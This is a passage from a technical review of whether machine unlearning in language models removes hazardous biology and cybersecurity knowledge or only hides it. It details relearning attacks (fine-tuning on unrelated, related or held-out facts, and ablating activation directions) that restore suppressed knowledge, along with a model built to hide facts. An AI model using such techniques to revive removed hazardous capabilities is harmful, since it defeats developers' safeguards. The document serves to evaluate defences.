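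Each training example has an input, such as a question, and a label, such as the correct answer. Before the model trains on an example, the experimenter records its loss on the label, which in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A model that guesses among four options has a loss of 2 bits, and one that is sure of the right answer has a loss near zero. The experimenter adds up these losses over the first pass through the n examples. When training is finished, the experimenter measures the average loss L on fresh test examples and subtracts n times that amount:

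EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n × L

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story in which Alice and Bob start with identical models and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their models on it in the same way, so the models stay identical. The sum of the losses is the length of Alice's whole message. The formula subtracts the bits it would take to send the same number of new answers using the finished model, and the difference is what the model has absorbed.

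Suppose two models start by guessing among four options and end with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first has losses of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2 bits on its first three examples and 0.1 on each of the next seven. These add up to 3.5 bits, and subtracting 10 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 2.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.1 over 1,000 examples. Its losses add up to about 1,050 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of about 950 bits. Both models improve by the same amount, but the second absorbs nearly 400 times as much information, which suggests that it is learning something new.

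Donoway and colleagues predict two differences between eliciting an ability and teaching one. In elicitation, total EDL is small compared with the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, total EDL is large, and EDL per example may rise at first.

One of their toy models shows why it may rise. A task consists of K separate concepts, and each example illustrates one of them at random. The model has a high loss on a concept until it has seen one example of it, and a low loss from then on, with a difference of Δ bits. After n examples, the model has seen about K(1 − e^(−n/K)) concepts, each of which cost Δ extra bits the first time. The share of concepts it has not seen is about e^(−n/K), and these still add to the test loss. Subtracting gives

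EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a difference of 2 bits, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | about 63 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 179 | about 83 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | nearly all | 200 | 0.20 |

The first ten examples contribute little because what the model learns from them applies to only a tenth of the test. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, then falls because most later examples repeat concepts the model has already seen. If the model needed only one example to identify which of its existing abilities to use, EDL per example would fall from the start.

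Experiments on real models support the broad prediction. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough to elicit much of a model's performance. Its tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 3,200 bits, so most of the information needed for that improvement must already have been in the model.

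An experimenter can look for an early rise in the EDL curve without a never-trained control, which is an advantage over relearning time. But EDL depends on how the model is trained. Donoway and colleagues give the example of two runs that reach the same test loss, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate. The slower run has high losses for longer, so its EDL is higher. For the same reason, a defence that slows fine-tuning could make recovered knowledge look newly learned.

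EDL also measures only learning that carries over to the test examples. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is zero when the labels are random, however thoroughly the model memorises them. Made-up birthdays are an example, since learning some of them doesn't help the model predict the rest. A low EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if performance on the test examples has improved.

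## Fine-tuning on text that does not contain the missing facts

A control model that was never trained on the hazardous subject is expensive to make, and for most such subjects nobody has one. A cheaper way to rule out new learning is to fine-tune the unlearned model on text that does not contain the missing facts. If the model can answer virology questions again after training on articles about railways, it did not learn the answers from those articles, so they must already have been in its weights. The same test works on an image classifier if it is fine-tuned only on the retain set.

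Much less follows if the score stays low. The facts may be gone, or the training may have failed to undo whatever was hiding them. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that latent and missing are equally likely at the start. The training restores latent facts 60% of the time, and it causes a misleading rise in 2% of the cases where the facts are missing. Then

P(latent | rise) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 97%

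P(latent | no rise) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98) ≈ 29%

A rise in accuracy on the missing facts after this training makes it nearly certain that the model still had them, while no rise only lowers that probability from 50% to 29%. It would fall to 5% if the training restored latent facts 95% of the time, but nobody knows that success rate for a new unlearning method.

### Unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, looked for attack text with very little mutual information with the target. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. RMU had lowered the first version's score to 29.9%. They made the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent, and it scored 29.5%. For the third, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary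 safety-training method, to teach the model to refuse, and it scored 27.9%.

Fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set raised the RMU model to 61.6%, the DPO model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%. A thousand samples fully restored all three.

Łucki and colleagues call this text unrelated, but the biology retain set consists of general biology papers, and the keyword filter used to remove topics close to the test questions may have missed some. The small amount of text is a better reason to think the model did not learn the answers from it. The RMU model gained 31.7 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions. Ten samples of at most 1,024 tokens contain about 10,000 tokens, or 25 for each regained answer, and general biology papers could hardly contain the answers at that rate. This argument is weaker for a thousand samples, which may contain a million tokens, so the partial recovery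 after ten samples is better evidence that the model already had the knowledge than the full recovery after a thousand.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without training the model or changing its weights. At each layer, they computed the average difference between the original model's activations and the RMU model's, and removed that direction while the RMU model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%. When they estimated the direction without the original model, it scored at most 54.6%.

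Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They tested RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores after 1,000 steps of training on web text. When they trained on biology text from Wikipedia instead, 100 steps were usually enough.

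| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Web pages contain some biology, but it is very unlikely that each model learned almost exactly as much from them as it had lost.

### Related text

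Text closer to the target topic often restores more knowledge, but it is also more likely to contain some of the answers. Researchers often call such text benign, meaning harmless to read, but the model may still learn some of the missing facts from it.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 use public articles to write general background about the things each question mentioned. They told GPT-4 to leave out the answers, then had it check the text and cut any passage that contained one. They tested the model on 70 biology and cybersecurity questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B's average score from 5.92 to 1.27, and training on the background text raised it to 6.2.

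The filter checked for answers, so it could miss text that makes a question easy without answering it. For example, one test question is what a herpes virus gains by carrying its own version of an enzyme that cells also have. An article explaining what the enzyme does could pass the filter and still give a reader most of what they need to answer. However, at most 15 of the 70 questions had background written for them, so the text is unlikely to have taught the model most of the answers.

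One way to check whether the text gives away the missing facts is to put it in the prompt of a model that lacks the knowledge and see which questions the model now gets right. The experimenter can then leave those questions out of the test. This check catches answers the model can infer from the text as well as those the text states, though a weak model may miss some inferences.

The other check is to fine-tune a control model that was never trained on the missing facts on the same text. Hu and colleagues did this with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors who don't appear in any ordinary model's training data. They fine-tuned on text that mentioned one book by each author, then tested whether the models could name the others. The unlearned model, a version of Phi-1.5, recovered up to 40% of the targets, while the control recovered none. The unlearned model did worse with longer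 fine-tuning because it began to produce variations on the one title it had seen for each author. This check is harder to run for real biology, which is in every ordinary model's training data, so the control has to be a model trained on data with the relevant material filtered out.

Experimenters can also avoid the problem by choosing a target that related text could not contain. Hu and colleagues had a Llama-2 model memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, unlearned them, and then trained the model on general facts about the characters. They gave it the first 40 words of a passage and compared its continuation with the next 40, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.19, and training on the general facts raised it to 0.78. After unlearning with NPO, the same training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72, and after three other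 methods it raised the score to between 0.44 and 0.53. A summary of who Hermione is does not contain the wording of a particular page, so this is much clearer evidence of latent knowledge than the result for the medical articles, although it rests on only 15 passages.

A smaller experiment suggests why related text works. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names that included "Anthony" followed by "Mark", then unlearned the names until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model then produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in 100% of tests if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, 97% if five times, 23% if three times, and 0% if once. They argue that unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the association between them, so restoring one brought back the other. The model had memorised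 the lists in every case, so the 0% result may mean only that the association was too weak for this training to revive.

### Format and general repair

All four unlearned models in Doshi and Stickland's experiment scored below the 25% expected from guessing, three of them well below. The models often gave no answer, which the test counts as wrong, and this accounts for much of the apparent loss. Zephyr-7B with LLMU answered only about 27% of the WMDP-Bio questions, but got 69% of those right, slightly more than the original model did.

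If a model that had really lost the facts learned only to answer with a letter, its score would rise from 3% to 25%. If it also learned to pick the longest option, its score would reach 46%, which would look like a substantial recovery.

Repairing a model's general abilities can have the same effect. After Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to remove Wikipedia biology from Zephyr-7B, the model's perplexity on web text was about two billion, compared with 7.9 for the original. Fine-tuning on almost any readable text would improve it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's score on a general test of conversation from 7.33 to 4.7, and fine-tuning on the attack text raised it back to 7.12. Some of the unlearned model's replies to the hazardous questions were strings of repeated fragments. GPT-4 scored these replies largely for relevance, so part of the rise in their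 score from 1.27 to 6.2 came from the model writing sentences again.

The score after training should therefore be compared with that of a working model that knows the test format but not the facts, rather than with the unlearned model's own score. For WMDP-Bio this baseline could be 50% or a little more, because the answer options contain clues. The models trained on web text scored 66% to 73%, and the RMU model scored 61.6% after ten samples. These scores are all well above the baseline, so the models must have regained biological knowledge.

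The NPO model's 52.7% is less convincing. Łucki and colleagues had trained the NPO and DPO models not to give the correct option in multiple-choice biology questions, and they also used multiple-choice text to attack these two models, whereas they used plain text for the RMU model. Some of the NPO model's gain could therefore have come from practice at answering such questions. Fine-tuning a filtered model on similarly unrelated text, such as WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), would help show how large this effect is.

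Hu and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version of their test. Fine-tuning on related English text raised the accuracy of a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 24.7% to 47.8%, a German version of the text raised it to 43.8%, and gibberish left it at 25.1%. This shows that the content of the text matters, but gibberish is a poor control for the repair of general abilities because it cannot make a model fluent. Ordinary prose on another subject would be a better control. Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice answers in a model unlearned with RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material.

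### Comparing texts on the same models

Two studies from 2026 each fine-tuned the same unlearned models on target, related and unrelated text. *Beyond Forgetting* used unlearning methods similar to RMU, some of which push the model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed vector that is either random or represents a concept such as positive sentiment. Fine-tuning on a small number of samples from the forget set, or from related papers, restored the lost knowledge, but fine-tuning on WikiText did not. Someone who had tried only WikiText might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

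Fine-tuning on cybersecurity text, which is also unrelated to biology, did raise WMDP-Bio accuracy for several of the models. Five samples raised the model with the random vector from 26.8% to 58.1%. Three models made by the opposite method, which removes a concept from the activations on forget-set text, gained between 13 and 23 points. The same attack raised the model pushed towards positive sentiment only from 26.5% to 27.6%. But when the experimenters removed a direction from that model's activations, it scored 64.1%, about the same as the original model, so its weights still contained the biology knowledge that fine-tuning had not recovered.

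Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared attack texts on TOFU using Llama-3.2 models with one billion and three billion weights. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1. A higher score means the model can complete an answer after being given less of it. The never-trained control learned about the authors in the retain set but not those in the forget set.

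| Model | Before the attack | Retain text only | Forget text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, RMU | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.420 | 0.701 |
| 3 billion weights, RMU | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |
| 3 billion weights, gradient ascent | 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.098 | 0.581 |
| 3 billion weights, never-trained control | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Training on retain and forget text together restored most of what the larger RMU model had lost, although the model looks robust to training on either alone. The combined text contains the answers, so a control is needed to rule out new learning. The control reached only 0.075 after the same training, so nearly all of the RMU model's rise to 0.810 must be recovery. Training on retain text repaired the gradient-ascent model's collapsed general ability and also brought back facts about the forgotten authors, although the text did not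 contain those facts.

Chen and colleagues suggest why retain text can fail. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is

gradient = (error signal at output i) × (activation of input j)

If the input to a weight is active on the forgotten material but inactive on retain text, the weight's gradient on retain text is zero, so training on retain text doesn't reverse any change that unlearning made to it. This argument covers only the immediate effect of a training step. It also doesn't explain why training on forget text alone had so little effect on the larger RMU model, which is probably in part because the forget set is small and provided only about 50 training steps.

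Recovery also depends on the training settings. In Chen and colleagues' separate test of a smaller RMU model, fine-tuning on the combined text raised extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.461, but only to 0.047 when they halved the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, none of the models they tested recovered much. They disregard settings under which no unlearned model recovers, because those results don't measure robustness. A low score after an attack is more informative if the same attack has already worked on a model known to have latent knowledge.

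Sorting texts by subject may also be misleading. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. It re-examines BLUR, a benchmark that groups attack texts by how relevant their topic is to the target. In BLUR's Harry Potter test, the least relevant text was about as similar to the target in structure as the more relevant texts, and about as effective at restoring the lost material. If so, the best text for ruling out new learning would be on a different subject but with sentences structured like the target's. Such text could not supply the facts but would have a good chance of making them accessible. It might also give the model practice with the test's format, so the experimenter would still need to know how a model without the facts scores after the same training.

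## Testing on held-out facts

The ideal attack text would resemble the missing facts closely enough to make them accessible again, but would not help anyone work them out. Other facts that the developer unlearned at the same time come close to this. Suppose unlearning has left a model unable to give the date when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain or when the arcade game Pac-Man came out. Fine-tuning the model on Pac-Man's release date provides no information about the Spanish monarchy. If the model can then also date the king's accession, and does equally well on many other such questions, those dates must already have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger built their test on this idea.

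### How the test works

The experimenter picks facts that the model knows, making sure nobody could realistically guess one of them from the others and the rest of the training data. The developer applies unlearning to all of them. The experimenter then splits them at random into revealed facts, which the attacker receives along with the weights, and held-out facts, which the attacker never sees. The attack is ordinary fine-tuning of the unlearned model on the revealed facts, and the result is the model's accuracy on the held-out facts afterwards. Deeb and Roger call the revealed facts T, the held-out facts V and the attack "retraining on T".

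Because the facts are independent, the attack text cannot teach the model the held-out ones. Training on it may still make the held-out facts accessible, because the developer unlearned both groups in the same way. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency not to state facts of this kind, training it to state some may undo that tendency for the rest. The attacker can also train on hundreds of facts for several passes, whereas an attack has to stay small if its text might contain the test answers.

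Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

U* = argmin_U max_A E[ Accuracy_V( A_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) ) ]

The original weights are θ, and U_{T∪V} is an unlearning method applied to all the facts. A_T is an attack on the resulting model that uses only the revealed facts, T, and Accuracy_V is the attacked model's score on the held-out facts, V. E averages this score over random splits of the facts. The attacker chooses the attack with the highest average score, and the developer looks for the unlearning method that keeps that score low.

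No experiment can try every attack, so a measured score is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A low score therefore does not prove that the mutual information is zero.

### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
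| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Made-up names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

Deeb and Roger split MMLU by category, with four categories revealed, one held out and the other five used as the retain set. WMDP needed the most work, because many of its questions test the same information in different words. They used keywords to remove questions that test a skill, such as predicting a program's output. They then compared the remaining questions using a model that turns text into numbers, and removed any whose wording or answer was too similar to another's. This left 785 of the original 3,260 questions. Most of the discarded questions were not duplicates, but a strict filter was safer than one that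 let duplicates through.

Each experiment used 628 questions as revealed facts and 157 as held-out facts. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on their main model, Llama 3 8B. The methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on statements of the wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

Deeb and Roger ran unlearning on plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test. Each attack made six passes through the revealed facts, and they repeated it with six learning rates and two choices of held-out group.

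### What the attack recovered

RMU and gradient difference substantially lowered accuracy on the three pretrained datasets, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After the attack, accuracy on the held-out facts was close to its original level for all three methods. The recovery rate, which compares the attacked model with the original one, was above 88% in every case.

These methods may have failed to remove the facts thoroughly because they had to preserve the model's other abilities. To test this, Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25%. The attack still restored high accuracy on the Years questions. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. After a wider search for good training settings, the attack also worked against RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's representations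 of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder.

The made-up birthdays gave a different result. The attack recovered them well after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model scored 98%, a 35% recovery rate would mean 34% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in relatively superficial changes to the weights, which unlearning can reverse. They tested only one dataset of facts learned by fine-tuning, but the result suggests that an unlearning method may pass tests such as TOFU, which insert facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, and still fail on facts from pretraining.

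An earlier version of the paper reported that the attack did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Replacing the duplicates eliminated most of the recovery after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. It is unclear why so few duplicates had such a large effect, since a second birthday for the same name would not reveal the first. But small flaws in a dataset can evidently reverse the conclusion of this test.

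### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after the attack) / (original model's accuracy after the same attack)

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. The original model also goes through the attack so that both models get the same practice with the question format.

Suppose the original model scores 64% and the unlearned one 57%. The recovery rate is 57/64, or 0.89. However, a model that knew none of the facts would score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25/64, or 0.39. Subtracting the 25 points from both scores gives a better measure:

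corrected rate = (57 − 25) / (64 − 25) = 32/39 ≈ 0.82

A model that only guesses scores zero on this scale. Without the correction, its rate would be 28% if the original model scored 90%, and 63% if the original scored 40%, so uncorrected rates from different datasets are hard to compare. The main finding holds after the correction. With an original score of 64%, a recovery rate of 88% becomes 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

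Random guessing may be too low a baseline, because a model without the facts can still use clues in the questions, such as the length of the options. A more general formula replaces 25 with b, the score that such a model would reach after the same attack. The corrected rate in the example would be 0.79 if b were 31%, but only 0.61 if b were 46%, which is the score from always picking the longest option on the full WMDP-Bio. The right baseline depends on how many of these clues remain in the questions, and removing duplicates does not remove them.

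The scores also have sampling error, which Deeb and Roger put at up to 5.5 percentage points for an average over two groups of 157 questions. Even if the original model's 64% were exact, the unlearned model's true score in the example could be anywhere from 51.5% to 62.5%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 0.68 to 0.96.

A high recovery rate does not show that the attack achieved much, because an unlearning method that did nothing would have a recovery rate of 1. The score before the attack therefore matters too, but a low score can reflect general damage to the model. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had broken. Its accuracy on the target questions rose by 16.5 percentage points, while its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. They conclude that fine-tuning had partly repaired the model and had not restored the targeted knowledge. Holding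 facts back does not prevent this kind of rise, because it only stops the model from learning those facts from the attack text.

### Why relearning some facts restores others

Training on one set of facts can bring back another, unrelated set. Researchers found this effect in neural networks decades before anyone tried to make language models forget. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) credits Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) with first describing it.

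A small network first learned 100 associations, each linking a random string of ten zeros and ones to another. It then learned five new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which made it worse at all 100. Finally, it was retrained on 50 of the old associations and tested on the other 50. Early in the retraining, the unpractised associations improved almost as much as the practised ones. This happened even when the network practised only ten of the 100. Because the strings were random, the practised associations contained no information about the others.

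Hinton and Plaut explain that the network stores each association across many weights, and each weight helps store many associations. The interfering training had moved all the weights away from values that suited the whole set of associations. Relearning part of the set pushes them back towards those values, which also helps the rest. They compare this to correcting pictures from an out-of-focus camera. Someone with a sharp picture and a blurred picture of the same scene can work out how to undo the blur, then apply the same correction to pictures of other scenes.

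The simplest case is a network with two weights, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. The pairs of weights that satisfy the first association form a line, and those that satisfy the second form another. A network that satisfies both is at the point where the lines cross. Random interference moves it away from that point in a random direction. Relearning the first association then moves it straight towards the first line, and from more than half of the possible starting points this also moves it closer to the second line.

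Hinton and Plaut also calculated the size of the effect for a network without intermediate layers, at the very start of relearning. For random strings of zeros and ones, a small step that helps one association helps another by a quarter as much on average. If the network practises m associations, the expected improvement on an unpractised association, divided by that on a practised one, is

ratio = 0.25m / (1 + 0.25(m − 1))

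The 1 in the denominator is the benefit that a practised association gets from its own training. With 50 practised associations the ratio is 0.94, and with ten it is 0.77. The effect shrinks as relearning goes on, and it disappears if the inputs are at right angles, because a step that helps one association then does nothing for another.

The transfer depends on the network's starting weights. If a network had never learned the associations, its weights would not be in any special position relative to the point where the lines cross, so practising some associations would not be expected to help with unrelated ones. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) uses this to distinguish recovery from generalization, which earlier explanations had confused. Recovery depends on the original learning, whereas generalization, in which practice on some items helps with others because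 they are related, does not. The study compared weights before and after relearning and found that networks with intermediate layers could show recovery without any generalization. When there was more recovery, the weights had also moved further back towards the values they had after the original learning.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that the restoration can last in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They induced forgetting by adding random noise to the weights. Under their assumptions, relearning removes on average a share n₂/n of the error on each unpractised association, where n₂ is the number of practised associations and n the number of weights. Practising 90 out of 100 associations therefore removes an average of 90% of the error on the other ten in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000. A large network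 with spare capacity may thus recover little, even though the noise has moved its weights just as far. These figures do not apply to language models, which are not linear, but they are a reason to be cautious about reading too much into weak recovery.

Stone and Jupp also considered a control in which the network learns new associations of the same kind instead of relearning old ones. They proved that the expected benefit is smaller, but it is not necessarily zero. Harvey and Stone (1996) found that training on most new, unrelated sets could improve imperfect recall of an old one. For language models, a similar control would be to fine-tune the unlearned model on facts it had never known, in the same format as the revealed ones. If that restored the held-out facts just as well, their recovery would not depend on training on the revealed facts in particular. The held-out answers would still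 have come from the weights, because the new facts do not contain them either.

### When hidden facts stay hidden

The attack works by undoing something the revealed and held-out facts have in common. Deeb and Roger worried that a model might instead hide facts one by one, withholding some people's birthdays while still giving others. To test whether the attack would still work, they built a model that hides facts this way but still contains the information.

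Researchers fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers on made-up birthdays until the model got 98% right. They then froze that half and used gradient difference to train the second half to suppress some of the birthdays while preserving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. Since the first half had not changed, the suppressed birthdays were still in the weights. The attack quickly brought accuracy on them back to 83%, even though hiding them had taken many attempts.

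The same attack recovered the same kind of fact when the information was known to be present, so the low recovery rate for ordinary birthdays after normal gradient difference is some evidence that the information was gone. The evidence is limited because all the hiding in the artificial model took place in one half of its layers. Deeb and Roger think the attack might fail if each fact were hidden in a different place.

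A test on held-out facts can badly miss knowledge that a network still has, as *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) shows with simple networks. The network forgets because all its weights shrink towards zero by the same proportion. If every weight halves, every output halves too, and doubling the weights would restore all the associations perfectly. Yet relearning half of the associations makes the network worse at the rest. With 100 weights and 100 associations, the average squared error on the unpractised half roughly doubles, from about 0.25 to about 0.5. This happens because relearning moves the weights in a direction that fits the practised associations but doesn't help the others. The experiment differs from the earlier one, in which practice helped, only in how the network forgot.

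Unlearning methods from 2026 make this worry more pressing. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the held-out test to Llama-3.1-8B, using the Years questions and a further filtered version of WMDP-Deduped. They revealed 80% of the facts and held out the rest. One of their starting points was MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers at right angles to their original values. They added a filter that removes the most common directions from each weight update. They then added their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the most common directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The table gives accuracy on these questions before and after the attack.

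| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | Years, before | Years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with filter | 22.1% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with filter and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on Years. After the attack, the RMU model had about 91% of the original model's knowledge of the dates, corrected for guessing, which is similar to what Deeb and Roger had found. MCU with the filter ended close to chance. General damage to the model does not explain this, since its MMLU score after biology unlearning was 64.5%, compared with 65.1% for the original.

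Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by how activations vary. Most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share, and the rest is spread thinly over many minor directions. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, and fine-tuning on similar text often reverses more than 90% of that change. Their approximate formula for how much of the change along one direction an attack reverses is

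share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. They go further and argue that longer training on related facts would not help much. Minor directions reflect what is peculiar to each example, so the updates from different examples mostly cancel out, and the attacker cannot rebuild the values that the held-out facts need.

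If this is right, the new method protects well against an attacker who has only related facts, but it changes the model in the way that the held-out test has most trouble detecting. The test would give a score near chance if unlearning had erased each fact, but also if it had only moved each fact along a separate direction that the revealed facts do not share. Repeating Deeb and Roger's artificial hiding experiment with changes confined to minor directions could show how serious this problem is. Keeping a copy of the original weights would prove that the change is reversible. If the attack failed to restore facts hidden this way, its failure on the new methods would be weak evidence that they remove knowledge.

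Xiao and colleagues also report the rise in accuracy during the attack, which can be misleading by itself. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy went from 20.2% to 37.2% for MLP Breaking with the filter, a rise of 17 points, and from 31.7% to 43.3% for RMU with the filter and MCU, a rise of less than 12. The RMU model knew more after the attack, even though its smaller rise makes the defence look better. Part of the MLP Breaking model's rise only brought it from below chance up to chance. Rises are easier to compare between models that start from the same accuracy.

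### Leakage between facts

All of this assumes that the revealed facts do not teach the held-out ones. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger had a control model that had never learned any of them. Its best score of 31.2% is about what luck would produce, so it need not indicate leakage. A model guessing on 157 four-option questions averages 25%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the best of 36 independent attempts (six passes at each of six learning rates) would average around 32%. The real attempts were not independent, so the best score expected from luck is somewhat lower, but still close to 31.2%.

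They had no such control for the pretrained datasets, so the case that those facts are independent depends on how they chose them. For WMDP-Deduped, they also checked the most similar remaining pairs by hand, and these did not seem to be about the same facts. Less obvious kinds of leakage are possible. For example, the options for the year of Juan Carlos's accession were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. If the people or programs that write such questions tend to put wrong years on both sides of the right one, a model might learn from the revealed questions to avoid the earliest and latest options. That would raise its score to 50% without any knowledge of history. The original model can learn this too, but it gains less because it already knows many of the answers, so dividing by its score does not remove the problem.

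Skills are even harder to test this way. Training a model on some programming tasks teaches it to do others, even if it has never programmed before, so there is no way to split the tasks into groups where training on one does not help with another.

The same difficulty applies to behavioural tendencies. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, used separate attack and test data for five unlearning targets: three kinds of knowledge, a willingness to help with animal abuse, and a habit of flattering users. Existing methods suppressed the willingness to help with animal abuse about as well as the new method, RepSelect, but an attack with 371 harmful examples fully reversed the effect. A model that had never had this tendency might well learn it from 371 examples and then show it on new requests too, so the reversal is weak evidence that the tendency had survived unlearning. It is more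 useful to find that a model stays well behaved after such an attack, because it has then resisted both recovery and new learning.

For biology, Sondej and colleagues trained the attacker on paraphrases of 94 WMDP questions and tested 95 others. They avoided facts inserted by fine-tuning, citing Deeb and Roger's birthday result. They also measured the probability the model gives each token of the answer, which avoids guessing among four options but makes the scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Across all five targets and three models, RepSelect lowered the post-attack probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods.

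That comparison does not mean that the older methods hid 4 to 40 times as much knowledge. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. When they unlearned biology in Llama-3.1-8B within that limit, even the strongest older method did not lower the answer probability much before the attack. Much of the knowledge had stayed accessible, so the attack had little to recover.

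### Choosing the attack by its result

A relearning attack can fail because of its settings alone, as it did with three of the five optimizers that Chen and colleagues tried. Deeb and Roger therefore searched over learning rates and kept the best result.

However, they chose both the learning rate and the number of passes by accuracy on the held-out facts, and then reported that same accuracy. This favours settings that did well on those questions by chance. Sondej and colleagues similarly report the highest score from ten passes, to represent an attacker who stops training at the best moment. A real attacker who doesn't know the answers can't identify that moment, but could estimate it roughly by holding back some of the revealed facts from training and testing on them.

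The few extra points hardly matter when accuracy returns to 57%, since a never-taught model gets the same advantage and reaches only 31%, but they matter much more near chance. If an experimenter chose the settings this way, a score of 30% or 31% after the attack would not be evidence of latent knowledge, and small differences between two strong defences would mean very little.

The developer's side of the comparison has the opposite problem, because Sondej and colleagues tuned every unlearning method over 30 trials to minimise the score after a single fine-tuning attack. Deeb and Roger's formula also minimises the score, but under the best of all attacks. The tuning may therefore favour methods that resist that one attack well over methods that remove the most information. With a third group of unlearned facts, the experimenter could choose the attacker's settings on that group and use the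 held-out facts only once, for the final score. But to find out whether a defence has merely adapted to one attack, someone has to try a different kind of attack that was not used in the tuning.

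## Retraining without the data as the reference point

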